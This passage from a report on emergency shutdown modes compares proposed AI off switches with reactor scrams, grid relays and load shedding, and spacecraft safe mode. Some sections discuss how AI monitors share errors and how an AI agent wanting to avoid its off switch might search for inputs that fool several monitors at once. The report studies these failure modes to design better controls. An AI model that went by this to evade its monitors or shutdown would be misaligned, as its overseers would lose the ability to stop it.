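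Better models may not fix this. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. So β could rise as the monitors improve, although each monitor would also make fewer mistakes.

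In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If there is a 10% chance that something the auditors share makes them all miss a problem, and each otherwise misses it 20% of the time independently, then one auditor misses 28% of problems, two miss 14% and three miss 11%. Adding more auditors cannot bring the rate below 10% unless one has different components. Ghanem and Al-Bander count a person who redoes an important check as sharing no components with the AI, though people and AI may still find the same cases hard.

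None of these experiments involved a system that was trying to fool its monitors. They measured how often AI models make the same mistakes by accident, and a capable adversary could probably get past all the monitors at least that often.

### How sure to be before acting

Voting rules determine how reliably a system detects danger, but not how sure an operator should be before activating the mode. As with earthquake alerts, that threshold depends on how much harm a false trip or a missed trip would do, and it can be found with a short calculation.

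Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the evidence so far. Let C_false be the cost of activating when there is no danger, and C_missed the extra loss from failing to activate when there is. Activating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Activating is the better choice when

p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

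p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If shutting down an AI service by mistake would cost $10 million, and missing an emergency would cost $990 million more than shutting down in response to it, the operator should shut the service down whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1%. Doctors use an equivalent calculation to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

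Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same threshold and warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines. A justified shutdown still costs money, so C_missed should be the loss the shutdown would have prevented minus the cost of the shutdown.

A subtler error is to count a harm twice, which can happen when the definition of the danger includes the harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that doctors can do this if they define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. The British clause, NC12, defines a catastrophic risk partly by how likely severe harm is, so an official using it might count the harm once in deciding whether such a risk exists and again in deciding whether it justifies a shutdown.

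The formula is also of little use when the possible loss is enormous. If a missed emergency could kill everyone, the threshold is so close to zero that almost any suspicion would justify a shutdown. The operator would then have the mode on most of the time and would face heavy pressure to bypass it.

### Why most alarms are false when emergencies are rare

Suppose a real emergency happens on one day in 1,000, and the monitor detects 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days it will raise, on average, 0.99 real alarms and 9.99 false ones (1% of 999), so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

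Catching more emergencies barely increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught every emergency, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of days would raise that share to about 50%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects hackers and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits its performance.

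By the cost formula, an alarm that is right 9% of the time justifies activation if a missed emergency would do more than about ten times as much harm as a false activation. That might hold for briefly suspending one agent but not for shutting down a service that hospitals use. This is a good argument for a graduated response, in which the operator could start with a restriction that does little harm and look for more evidence while it is in place.

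A second monitor could supply that evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and fully independent, about 91% of the alarms that both raise will be real. If the monitors share 10% of their errors, the figure falls to about 48%. If they share all their errors, it is 9%, the same as with one monitor.

### What the theory takes for granted

Failure rates like 0.02 a year come from years of records on many similar sensors. An AI monitor may be replaced within months, before anyone has such records. Sensors also wear out, whereas a blind spot in software is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. The IEC acknowledged in 2003 that engineers cannot put a number on many such built-in causes of failure and have to rely on judgement.

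The theory also assumes regular tests. Testing the single sensor every five years instead of every year raises its probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to about 0.05. After ten years without a test, the chance that it is broken is 18%. A shutdown mechanism built to comply with the American bill, which requires no drills, could also go untested for years.

The formulas do not account for an adversary. A draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 sets no requirements about malicious action outside the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

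An average failure rate doesn't predict how often programs will fail when an adversary chooses the inputs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, an input picked at random had about a 0.04% chance of making two or more programs fail together, but someone who knew which 429 inputs did so could use one every time. An AI agent that wanted to avoid its own off switch might search for such inputs.

The formulas also cannot show whether a sensor measures the right thing. Pressure bursts pipes, so a pressure reading measures the danger almost directly. A count of the suspicious messages a monitor flags measures the danger from an AI system much less directly. Three monitors could all count these messages correctly and still miss an emergency that produced none.

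## How often reactor, relay and spacecraft trips fire, and why

The formulas for false and missed trips require failure rates from real equipment. Operators of reactors, power grids and spacecraft have recorded thousands of emergency mode activations. These records show what usually triggers them and how much practice it took to make them rarer.

### What happens in a scram

A scram, or reactor trip, is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*. In a running reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them stops the chain reaction.

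In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Sensors track the reactor's power, pressure and coolant flow. When enough sensors give readings past a set limit, the protection system opens the circuit breakers that feed the magnets, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. An operator can also open the breakers by hand. The rods also drop if the magnets' power supply fails, much as a broken wire sets a railway signal to "stop".

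Reactor fuel stays radioactive after the chain reaction stops, and at first it still produces about 6% of its full-power heat. Pumps have to keep removing that heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but they melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

### Fewer scrams, mostly for ordinary reasons

The median American reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams in 1980 and none in 2000, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The table below also includes manual scrams. Its rates are the institute's yearly counts divided by reactor running time, which comes from *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023), a study by Idaho National Laboratory for the NRC.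 The last row uses *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally of NRC reports by the trade website NukeWorker.

| Year | Unplanned scrams in the US | Scrams per reactor per year of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 | 3.8 |
| 1992 | 203 | 2.4 |
| 1997 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 2003 | 113 | 1.2 |
| 2010 | 77 | 0.8 |
| 2019 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 2021–25 (average) | 41 | about 0.5 |

NukeWorker had logged only 19 scrams in 2026 by 10 November, a little over half the recent pace.

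Most scrams follow ordinary equipment trouble. Johnson and Ma classed about 3,000 trips between 1988 and 2022 as general transients, meaning trips whose cause did not directly impair heat removal afterwards. Examples include a turbine that stops, a partial loss of the boilers' water supply, and a spurious signal. Over the same period, they counted 91 trips with a loss of outside power and eight with a leak from the reactor's cooling system (five very small leaks and three ruptured steam generator tubes).

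An unplanned scram is therefore not necessarily a false activation. If the turbine stops, the plant can no longer use most of the reactor's heat, so shutting down is a sensible precaution even if no accident would have followed.

A count of scrams also leaves out any scram that should have happened but didn't. In February 1983, the automatic scram failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey because both breakers that should have released the rods stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time and discovered the first failure only when they investigated the second. The NRC issued a rule the next year to reduce the risk from such failures.

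### Why the number fell

American plants have to notify the NRC of a scram, usually within four hours, and later explain it in a written report. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. The NRC also keeps at least two inspectors at every plant. It publishes each plant's scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, with a colour rating, and inspects plants with bad ratings more.

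The industry created a second overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Its teams, which include staff from rival plants, inspect each member against standards stricter than the law, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. Members also share details of equipment failures, so when a fault causes a scram at one plant, others can fix the same fault before it causes a scram there. When scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, INPO and the industry took corrective measures.

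Owners had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a reactor that has scrammed sells no electricity. Over the last five years, reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to nearly full power, according to NukeWorker. The Nuclear Energy Institute partly credits a campaign by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to find single components whose failure could trip a whole reactor.

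The institute has an interest in making the industry look good. So many things also changed at once that nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline in scrams. The colour ratings cannot have caused most of it, because the NRC introduced them in 2000, when annual scrams had already fallen from 285 to 92. INPO's work and mandatory reporting fit the timing better.

Publishing scram counts could also make operators reluctant to scram a reactor by hand. Operators started about 40% of the scrams since 2011 that way, so they still do it, but the figure doesn't show how often they hesitated. An AI company would be similarly tempted to avoid precautionary shutdowns if investors or regulators counted every one against it.

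### Chernobyl, where shutting down added power

In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The reactor was an RBMK, which used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel. Each control rod had a neutron-absorbing section with graphite hanging below it. When operators withdrew a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with about a metre of water above and below. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced the lower water, which had been absorbing some neutrons, so the reaction near the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing section arrived.

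Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the button press at 01:23:40 and the first alarms for rapidly rising power three seconds later. The rods jammed before they were fully in. Experts still debate what started the runaway. Some think the rods did. Others think it started because the cooling pumps were slowing down and slightly warmer water was entering the core, which was enough to make water boil at the bottom and raise the power.

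The rods could increase or reduce power, depending on the state of the reactor. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that a scram would speed up the reaction if the reaction was weaker in the middle of the core than towards the top and bottom, and slow it if the middle was strongest. D’Angelo (1997), in *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, simulated the first seconds after the button press. The results matched the simulation in INSAG-7, an international report on the accident, but could not explain some recorded signals of excessive power.

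Start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had given a warning. Lowering 24 emergency rods there at first sped up the reaction, according to a letter translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl. Engineers had seen a slightly smaller effect with single rods at Chernobyl's own third and fourth units. The website's reliability is hard to judge, but INSAG-7 also describes the Ignalina discovery. The effect in the tests was only about 3% of the size needed to make the reaction run away almost instantly, so it may have looked harmless.

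RBMK reactors had shut down safely many times before 1986. Those shutdowns gave false reassurance because they began from states in which the rods worked as intended. An emergency mode needs testing from the abnormal states in which people are likely to use it. For an AI agent, that might mean testing a cutoff while the agent is halfway through changing the software that controls its own access.

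### Relays on the power grid

When a tree falls on a power line, the current surges and a protective relay makes a circuit breaker disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's grids, counts "misoperations", cases where a protection system fails to trip, trips too slowly or disconnects something that should have stayed connected.

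ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations as a percentage of all operations. The western grid had 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. In MRO's region, in the middle of the continent, the rate fell to nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, attributes the drop to better data and to work with the companies that own the relays. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) described misoperations across the continent as falling in number, rate and impact, though ReliabilityFirst notes that NERC still listed them as a concern in 2025.

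False activations greatly outnumber failures to activate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category and that most misoperations involved line protection. Common causes include wrong settings, faulty relays and failed communication links. The imbalance is partly deliberate, because a fault that stays connected can destroy equipment, while a well-run grid can usually lose one healthy line without cutting anyone off. Engineers also install backup relays, so when one relay misses a fault, another normally clears it a moment later by disconnecting a larger area. The backup trip leaves a record of the failure, so missed trips are much easier to count than they would be for AI.

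The misoperation rate depends partly on how many faults occur, so it would be a mistake to read it as a probability of failure on demand. If the western grid had half as many faults in a quarter, and so half as many correct relay operations, but still had 53 misoperations, the rate would rise from 4.3% to about 8%, though the relays would be no worse. An AI company could make the opposite mistake by treating a lower rate of false alarms as an improvement when it came only from a rise in real incidents.

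The rate is also a poor measure of how much damage misoperations do. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC recorded in 2024, down from 46 of 70 in 2023. Some of that is selection, since a misoperation can turn a routine fault into an event worth recording. But Oak Ridge notes that misoperations have made most cascading blackouts worse. When the grid is already under stress, an unnecessary trip that would otherwise barely matter can overload the remaining lines.

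NERC seems to recognise the limits of its rate. It planned to publish the first of its annual reports on misoperations by the end of 2026. NERC (2026) described the report as a "deep dive" into events that protection engineers could learn from, rather than a set of metrics.

### Safe mode on spacecraft

Spacecraft safe mode is the closest engineering match to a restricted state for AI, because software usually detects the problem and keeps the craft in the restricted state. In safe mode, the spacecraft switches off nonessential equipment, keeps its solar panels pointed to generate enough power, holds a safe temperature and stays able to receive commands. A full shutdown could permanently disable it, since equipment might freeze and nobody could contact it again.

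A spacecraft can restrict itself, but people on the ground generally have to diagnose the problem and order the return to normal. An AI system could work the same way, with automatic monitors able to impose a restriction but only people able to lift it.

*Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) describes a database of 240 safe mode events from 21 spacecraft, or about 11 each, that Imken and colleagues built in 2018. It starts with the Galileo mission to Jupiter, launched in 1989, and sorts causes into hardware, software, operations, the space environment and unknown. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post about the data, puts the chance that a spacecraft will enter safe mode within 200 days at 60%. If the risk were constant, that would mean about one event every seven months.

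Recovery often takes days. Juno, which orbits Jupiter, entered safe mode on 4 April 2025 during its 71st close approach to the planet, and SatNews reported on 10 April that it was back to normal. A radio signal from Jupiter takes less than an hour to reach Earth, so distance explains little of the delay. Pujari and colleagues count recovery as including the wait until the next scheduled contact, when controllers discover the problem, and the time they need to investigate it and prepare a fix. With weekly contact, discovery alone can take a week.

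Mission planners expect safe-mode interruptions and leave margin for them. This matters most for spacecraft with electric engines, which thrust gently for months at a time and stop in safe mode. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) still uses the statistical curves that Imken's group fitted to its data, and estimates that planning for one interruption covers about 90% of the likely scenarios in a 98-day stretch of thrust. A hospital that depends on an AI service could plan for interruptions in the same way if it knew how often to expect them.

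For the 2015 Pluto flyby, engineers set New Horizons to fix faults by itself and carry on, because it would have missed its chance to observe Pluto if it had entered safe mode and waited for instructions from the ground. Companies will want similar exceptions for AI systems that do urgent work. The exception was reasonable for New Horizons because the spacecraft had no goals that would lead it to avoid safe mode, but this is harder to assume about a capable AI agent.

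### How much practice each field needed

American reactors scrammed 1,780 times from 1988 to 1996, before the annual count first fell below 100. The decline began before 1988, so the total for the whole decline is higher, probably by thousands. Relay operations probably number in the tens of thousands, since the western grid alone would have about 25,000 in five years at its recent rate. The standard analysis of the 240 spacecraft safe mode events pools old and new missions as if they had the same underlying rate, so the events do not establish that spacecraft have improved.

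Only events that happen often have rates that can be estimated precisely. For pressurised-water reactors, Johnson and Ma estimate 0.95 general transients per reactor per year over the whole period, with a range of 0.91 to 0.99. They recorded only two losses of a vital direct-current supply, which powers essential controls, in 3,125 reactor-years, so the upper end of the range for that rate is about 18 times the lower end. For an accident that has never happened, the count gives only an upper limit on the rate.

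Even these ranges assume that events occur independently. On 14 August 2003, one blackout cut off outside power to eight American reactors, two-thirds of all such losses that year. AI failures could be less independent than reactor failures, since thousands of agents may run on the same model and fail for the same reason on the same day.

Full shutdowns of major AI services will probably be too rare to teach operators much. Small restrictions, such as suspending one agent or withdrawing one tool, could happen often enough for operators to learn from them, provided companies recorded them in a common format and investigated each one as nuclear plants do. But some of those lessons would stop applying whenever a company replaced its model. Nuclear engineers already lack enough operating experience with much simpler software. Liu, Ma and Lane, who reviewed failures of digital control systems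 in American plants, report that this is partly why the reliability of these systems is still hard to quantify.

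## Investigations of grid load shedding

*Load shedding* is an emergency mode in which a grid operator or its automatic equipment cuts off some electricity users so that the rest of the grid can keep running. Unlike the equipment that protective relays usually disconnect, these users are not at fault. Load shedding helped save the grid in Britain in 2019 and in Texas in 2021. It failed in Spain and Portugal in 2025 because it was designed for a different danger.

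### Why frequency falls when power runs short

Mains electricity is alternating current, with a frequency of 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Much of the power comes from heavy generators that spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency.

If customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, and they slow down. The frequency then falls by roughly

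f × P / (2E) each second,

where f is the frequency, P is the shortage of power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because that energy depends on the square of the speed, so losing 1% of the energy lowers the speed by only about half a percent.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and supply falls 1 gigawatt short of demand. The frequency would drop by 0.125 Hz a second and reach 48.8 Hz in about ten seconds if nothing responded. Operators therefore pay some power stations and batteries to raise their output automatically within seconds.

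If that response is too small, the frequency can fall so low that power stations disconnect, because running too slowly can damage their turbines. This deepens the shortage, so load shedding has to stop the fall before they disconnect. Spanish generators must stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, according to a government committee's report published in June 2025 by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office.

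### Automatic cuts and ordered cuts

Automatic shedding relies on relays at substations. Each relay measures the local frequency and disconnects a block of customers if the reading drops below a set threshold. Britain's scheme has nine stages, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* The first stage should cut 5% of demand, and each later one acts only if the frequency keeps falling. The scheme works in stages because cutting too much demand at once would push the frequency too high.

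The regional network companies choose the settings in advance, according to National Grid ESO, which operated the British grid at the time. Nobody in a control room has to approve the cut.

Ordered cuts suit a shortage that will last for hours or days. The operator tells local utilities how much demand to drop. The utilities switch off some neighbourhoods for a while, then restore those and switch off others. This shares out the hardship, and the operator can start based on a forecast, before the grid's frequency falls. But someone has to judge when to begin and how much to cut. National Grid ESO records ordered and automatic cuts separately, and did not count the automatic cut of 2019 as a "Demand Control Instruction".

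### Britain, 9 August 2019

Shortly before 5 p.m., lightning struck a transmission line and several generators disconnected almost at once. Britain lost about 2,100 MW of supply, but the operator had only 1,000 MW of automatic response, according to the UK government's *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019).

Small generators added to the shortage. Many have a relay that disconnects them when the frequency changes quickly, because a quick change can mean that a local network has separated from the main grid. This time the frequency was falling across the whole grid, and the relays disconnected generators that the grid badly needed, according to the trade magazine Network (2020). In effect, many small false activations helped to trigger the grid's emergency load shedding.

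Within 80 seconds of the lightning strike, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and the first stage of shedding cut off 1.1 million customers. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the official final report, puts the number at over 1 million across England and Wales. The frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes of the first losses, without triggering the other eight stages, and the network companies had reconnected everyone by 6.30 p.m.

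The mode worked for the grid, but some electricity users fared worse. The scheme disconnected Newcastle airport, while Ipswich hospital lost power because its own protection system operated, according to Networks' *Blackout report highlights need for review of security of supply standards*. UKERC thought the disconnected customers probably included railway signalling sites. Some electric trains also shut down automatically when the frequency dropped, and a number of them could not restart until a technician came to reset them, much as Japanese lifts needed engineers after the 2005 earthquake. Rail services took much longer to recover than the grid did.

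The activation was correct, but it may have been avoidable. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) found that widespread disconnection would not have happened if the operator had received more of the response it had paid for. A last-resort mode activates more often when the defences before it are weak, so investigators should treat each activation as evidence about those defences too.

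The same relays had cut off customers in May 2008, and National Grid (2009) investigated that event. Because the relays activate so rarely, an airport could be on the wrong list for a decade before anyone noticed.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with only weak links to the rest of the country. In February 2021, extreme cold sharply reduced gas production and forced unprepared gas-fired power stations offline (S&P Global, 2021). *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, states that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days, nearly half of the grid's record winter demand of 69,871 MW.

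ERCOT ordered cuts that reached 20,000 MW, the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history, according to a passage quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. FERC also gives a total of 23,418 MW, which includes cuts by neighbouring grid operators.

The operators used their judgement to decide when to cut power, based on the grid's frequency and the generators they were losing. In the early hours of 15 February, the frequency fell so low that more power stations would have disconnected within minutes if it had not recovered. The operators kept ordering cuts until it rose. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) describes the purpose of the cuts as avoiding "entire system blackouts". Without them, Texas would probably have had to restart its grid from a complete shutdown in freezing weather.

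But the cuts also reduced the supply of electricity, because some of them cut power to the wells, processing plants and compressors that supplied gas to power stations. Freezing equipment reduced gas production more than the power cuts did, but the losses from the cuts were easier to prevent. Many gas companies had never told their utilities which sites were critical, so the utilities did not know to keep the power on there.

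The rotation of outages also failed. Utilities try to spare circuits that serve hospitals and other critical sites. They also have to keep some circuits on for the automatic load-shedding scheme, because a relay cannot shed customers who are already off. All the cuts therefore had to come from the remaining circuits.

Suppose a utility must drop 30% of demand, about the share that 20,000 MW represents of record winter demand in Texas. If the circuits it can switch off carry 40% of demand, it can rotate the outages among them, but each circuit will be off three-quarters of the time. If they carry only 30%, everyone on them will have no power until the shortage eases. In Texas, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

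The cuts may have lasted no longer than the grid's shortage required, but they lasted far too long for a family in an unheated house. A rule for ending an emergency mode can therefore be sound overall and still leave some people restricted for days, unless it also limits how long each person can be cut off. The same problem could arise under the AI Kill Switch Act if the government ordered a company to throttle its model, because the company could meet its target by cutting off the same customers every day.

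### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes it in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E's expert panel, which included regulators, published its final report in March 2026.

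The blackout began with rising voltage. In the half hour before it, power had oscillated across the grid twice. Operators reduced the oscillations partly by exporting less power and reconnecting lines, but these steps raised the voltage. Generators then began to disconnect, some earlier than the rules allowed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists losses of 355 MW, 727 MW and 928 MW within about 20 seconds. Those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and caused more generators to disconnect.

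The resulting shortage made the frequency fall through every load-shedding threshold in about two seconds. The committee's report from La Moncloa gives these times:

| Threshold | Seconds after 12:33:00 | What the relays disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | 20.24 (first pump off) | Pumps that store energy by moving water uphill |
| 49.3 Hz | 20.50 | More pumps |
| 49.0 Hz | 20.60 | First block of customers |
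| 48.8 Hz | 20.76 | Second block |
| 48.6 Hz | 21.00 | Third block |
| 48.4 Hz | 21.38 | Fourth block |
| 48.2 Hz | 21.82 | Fifth block |
| 48.0 Hz | 22.04 | Sixth and last block |

Disconnecting pumps before customers is sensible, because stopping a pump does much less harm than cutting off a town. But the grid passed all six thresholds for disconnecting customers in 1.44 seconds, too quickly for anyone in a control room to intervene.

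The committee counted 2,037 MW of pumps shed. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives figures that add up to nearly 2,600 MW. After the last threshold, the frequency fell much more slowly for about half a second, which suggests that the cuts were having an effect. Then the fall sped up again, probably because more generators had disconnected. The relays had no more blocks of load to cut, and the grid collapsed.

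Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found the shedding schemes had performed as the rules required. An engineer counting failures on demand might therefore record a success. But the designers had planned for a shortage of generation, and their schemes could not counter a rise in voltage that kept disconnecting generators.

Another emergency measure worked against the shedding. To calm the oscillations, operators had set a direct-current cable to send a constant 1,000 MW to France, and it kept exporting that power while Spain was cutting off its own customers. The committee concluded that a different setting would at most have slowed the collapse.

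In July 2021, Spain and Portugal had also become separated from the rest of the European grid. Customers lost power then too, but the grid did not collapse. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reports that poor communication between the emergency services and a grid operator caused the incident. It left the peninsula short of imported power, which is the kind of problem load shedding can fix.

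### Why cutting demand can raise the voltage

Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage, and a shortage lowers it.

A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. For each of its three phases, the net amount it produces is roughly

ωCV² − ωLI²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current and ω is 2π times the frequency. C and L measure how readily the line stores energy in electric and magnetic fields. The first term barely depends on how much power customers are using, but the second shrinks quickly as they use less.

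Suppose a busy line produces 100 units of reactive power and absorbs 80, leaving a surplus of 20. If load shedding halves the current, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, or 20 units, and the surplus rises to 80. Unless something else absorbs the extra, the voltage rises, and the line then produces even more reactive power.

Demand was low on 28 April, so many Spanish lines were already lightly loaded. La Moncloa's committee concluded that the shedding may have added to the excess voltage. Red Eléctrica says that it helped spread the problem to the northern half of the country. The company has an interest in the matter, since its report puts much of the blame on generators, but disconnecting load from lightly loaded lines does tend to raise voltage. Neither report estimates the size of the effect. The shedding probably did not decide the outcome, because the committee also found that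 the excess voltage would have kept disconnecting generators regardless of frequency.

Spain did have equipment for the real problem, high voltage. Shunt reactors lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that there was no time to connect the rest.

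The high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation on Europe's official incident scale. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a Spanish law blog's reprint of an extract from the final report, explains that the scale requires more than 30 seconds of excess voltage. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds before it collapsed. A minimum duration keeps trivial events out of the records, but a similar rule for AI incidents could exclude the fastest ones.

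### Returning from a total blackout

Most power stations need electricity to start, so Spain's operators began with power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric stations that can start unaided. They built up small separate grids, added customers gradually and then joined the grids. The first Spanish customers, with a demand of 31 MW, got power back at 1.07 p.m. By 7 a.m. the next day, the operators had restored 99.95% of supply. They ended the formal state of emergency at 2.36 p.m., 26 hours after the collapse.

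According to Power Magazine, several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and neighbouring regions had to re-energise those regions. Telephone failures at local network companies and power stations also slowed restoration.

The British customers cut off in 2019 had power again in less than two hours. The main argument for disconnecting a million people who have done nothing wrong is that restoring part of a grid is much easier than restarting all of it.

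### Reforms since 2025

Spain changed its rules in June 2025 to let wind and solar plants help control voltage, according to a trade associations' statement in Strategic Energy Europe. The European panel recommended automatic switching for shunt reactors and a lower maximum voltage for Spain, which would leave more room before generators disconnect. It also called for emergency schemes that respond to rapid voltage changes, joint drills, and realistic restart tests every three years. Power Magazine notes that these recommendations are voluntary and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

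ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, could not make large users such as data centres reduce their consumption in an emergency, as the law firm McGuireWoods explains. *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025) reports that by October 2025 large users had asked to connect 205 gigawatts to the grid, up from 56 the year before, and that data centres accounted for 70% of the total. The total is almost three times the grid's record winter demand, though developers may never build many of the projects.

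Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires data centres and other large, non-critical users to accept cuts when the grid sheds load. Utilities must write procedures for these compulsory cuts and install any equipment they need. According to Utility Dive, the law also creates a voluntary programme in which users of at least 75 MW reduce their demand or switch to backup generators on request. The law firm Pillsbury says the compulsory cuts apply only to users connected after 31 December 2025, so data centres that were already connected are exempt. It says critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt too. Exempting the gas facilities avoids one of the mistakes of 2021.

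The law has taken longer to put into practice. The state's Public Utility Commission planned to finish its rule on connecting large users by mid-2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) reported that the standards were still a proposal on 20 March.

On 24 July 2026, the commission decided a first test case under the new law, about a data centre paired with a power station. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that emergency cuts to such a data centre can exceed the power station's capacity. For example, a data centre that uses 500 MW next to a 300 MW power station could have to cut its use by more than 300 MW.

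Senate Bill 6 shows that a government can require data centres to let an outside party cut their electricity. But the law would be a poor off switch for AI. Its trigger is a shortage of electricity, and data centres in the voluntary programme can comply by running on their own generators. This helps the grid as much as switching off would, but any AI model inside would keep running. An order to stop the model would have to cover the backup supply too. Grid operators would also need to plan for such an order, because disconnecting several very large data centres at once could raise the voltage nearby.

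### Why frequency is hard to fake

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, and it falls as a direct result of the shortage that load shedding is meant to fix. Many relays measure it separately and act without waiting for a central computer, so one faulty relay makes little difference. A customer who wanted to avoid being cut off could make the frequency look normal only by relieving the shortage or tampering with the relay. The traders who exploited California's power emergencies in 2000 and 2001 did so through schedules and prices rather than frequency.

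The relays in Spain and Portugal all depended on the same assumption about what an emergency would look like, so adding more of them would not have helped. A scheme that also measured voltage and responded suitably to it might have done better.

Nobody has found an equivalent of grid frequency for AI. An outside body could measure how much electricity a data centre uses or how much data leaves it, and these measurements would be harder for a model to alter than its own logs. But a high reading may only mean that the model is busy, and a dangerous agent might use little electricity and send out little data. The measurements look more useful for checking that a shutdown has worked. If a company reports that it has switched off a large cluster of chips, the cluster's power use should drop.

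### Choosing what to cut

Relays disconnect a circuit whether it supplies an airport or a shopping street, so someone has to decide in advance which customers go in each block. In Britain and Texas, these lists caused much of the avoidable harm. Lists also go out of date. A circuit that used to supply only homes may now have so many solar panels that it sends power to the grid, and cutting it off makes the shortage worse. The European panel suggested preventing relays from disconnecting such a circuit while it is exporting power.

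The most damaging mistakes involve cutting power to customers that the grid depends on, such as the gas compressors in Texas. An AI company could make a similar mistake if its security staff used a model to investigate incidents and then had to shut that model down during one. Its cloud provider might also use the model to manage the servers. Companies would need to identify these dependencies beforehand and keep an up-to-date list of them. They could discover what they had missed, with little disruption, by briefly suspending one model at a time on a quiet day.

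## Investigations of airspace closures and air traffic shutdowns

An emergency mode for air traffic has to stop further takeoffs and bring the aircraft already in the air down safely. This takes longer than disconnecting a town from the power grid, which relays can do in a fraction of a second.

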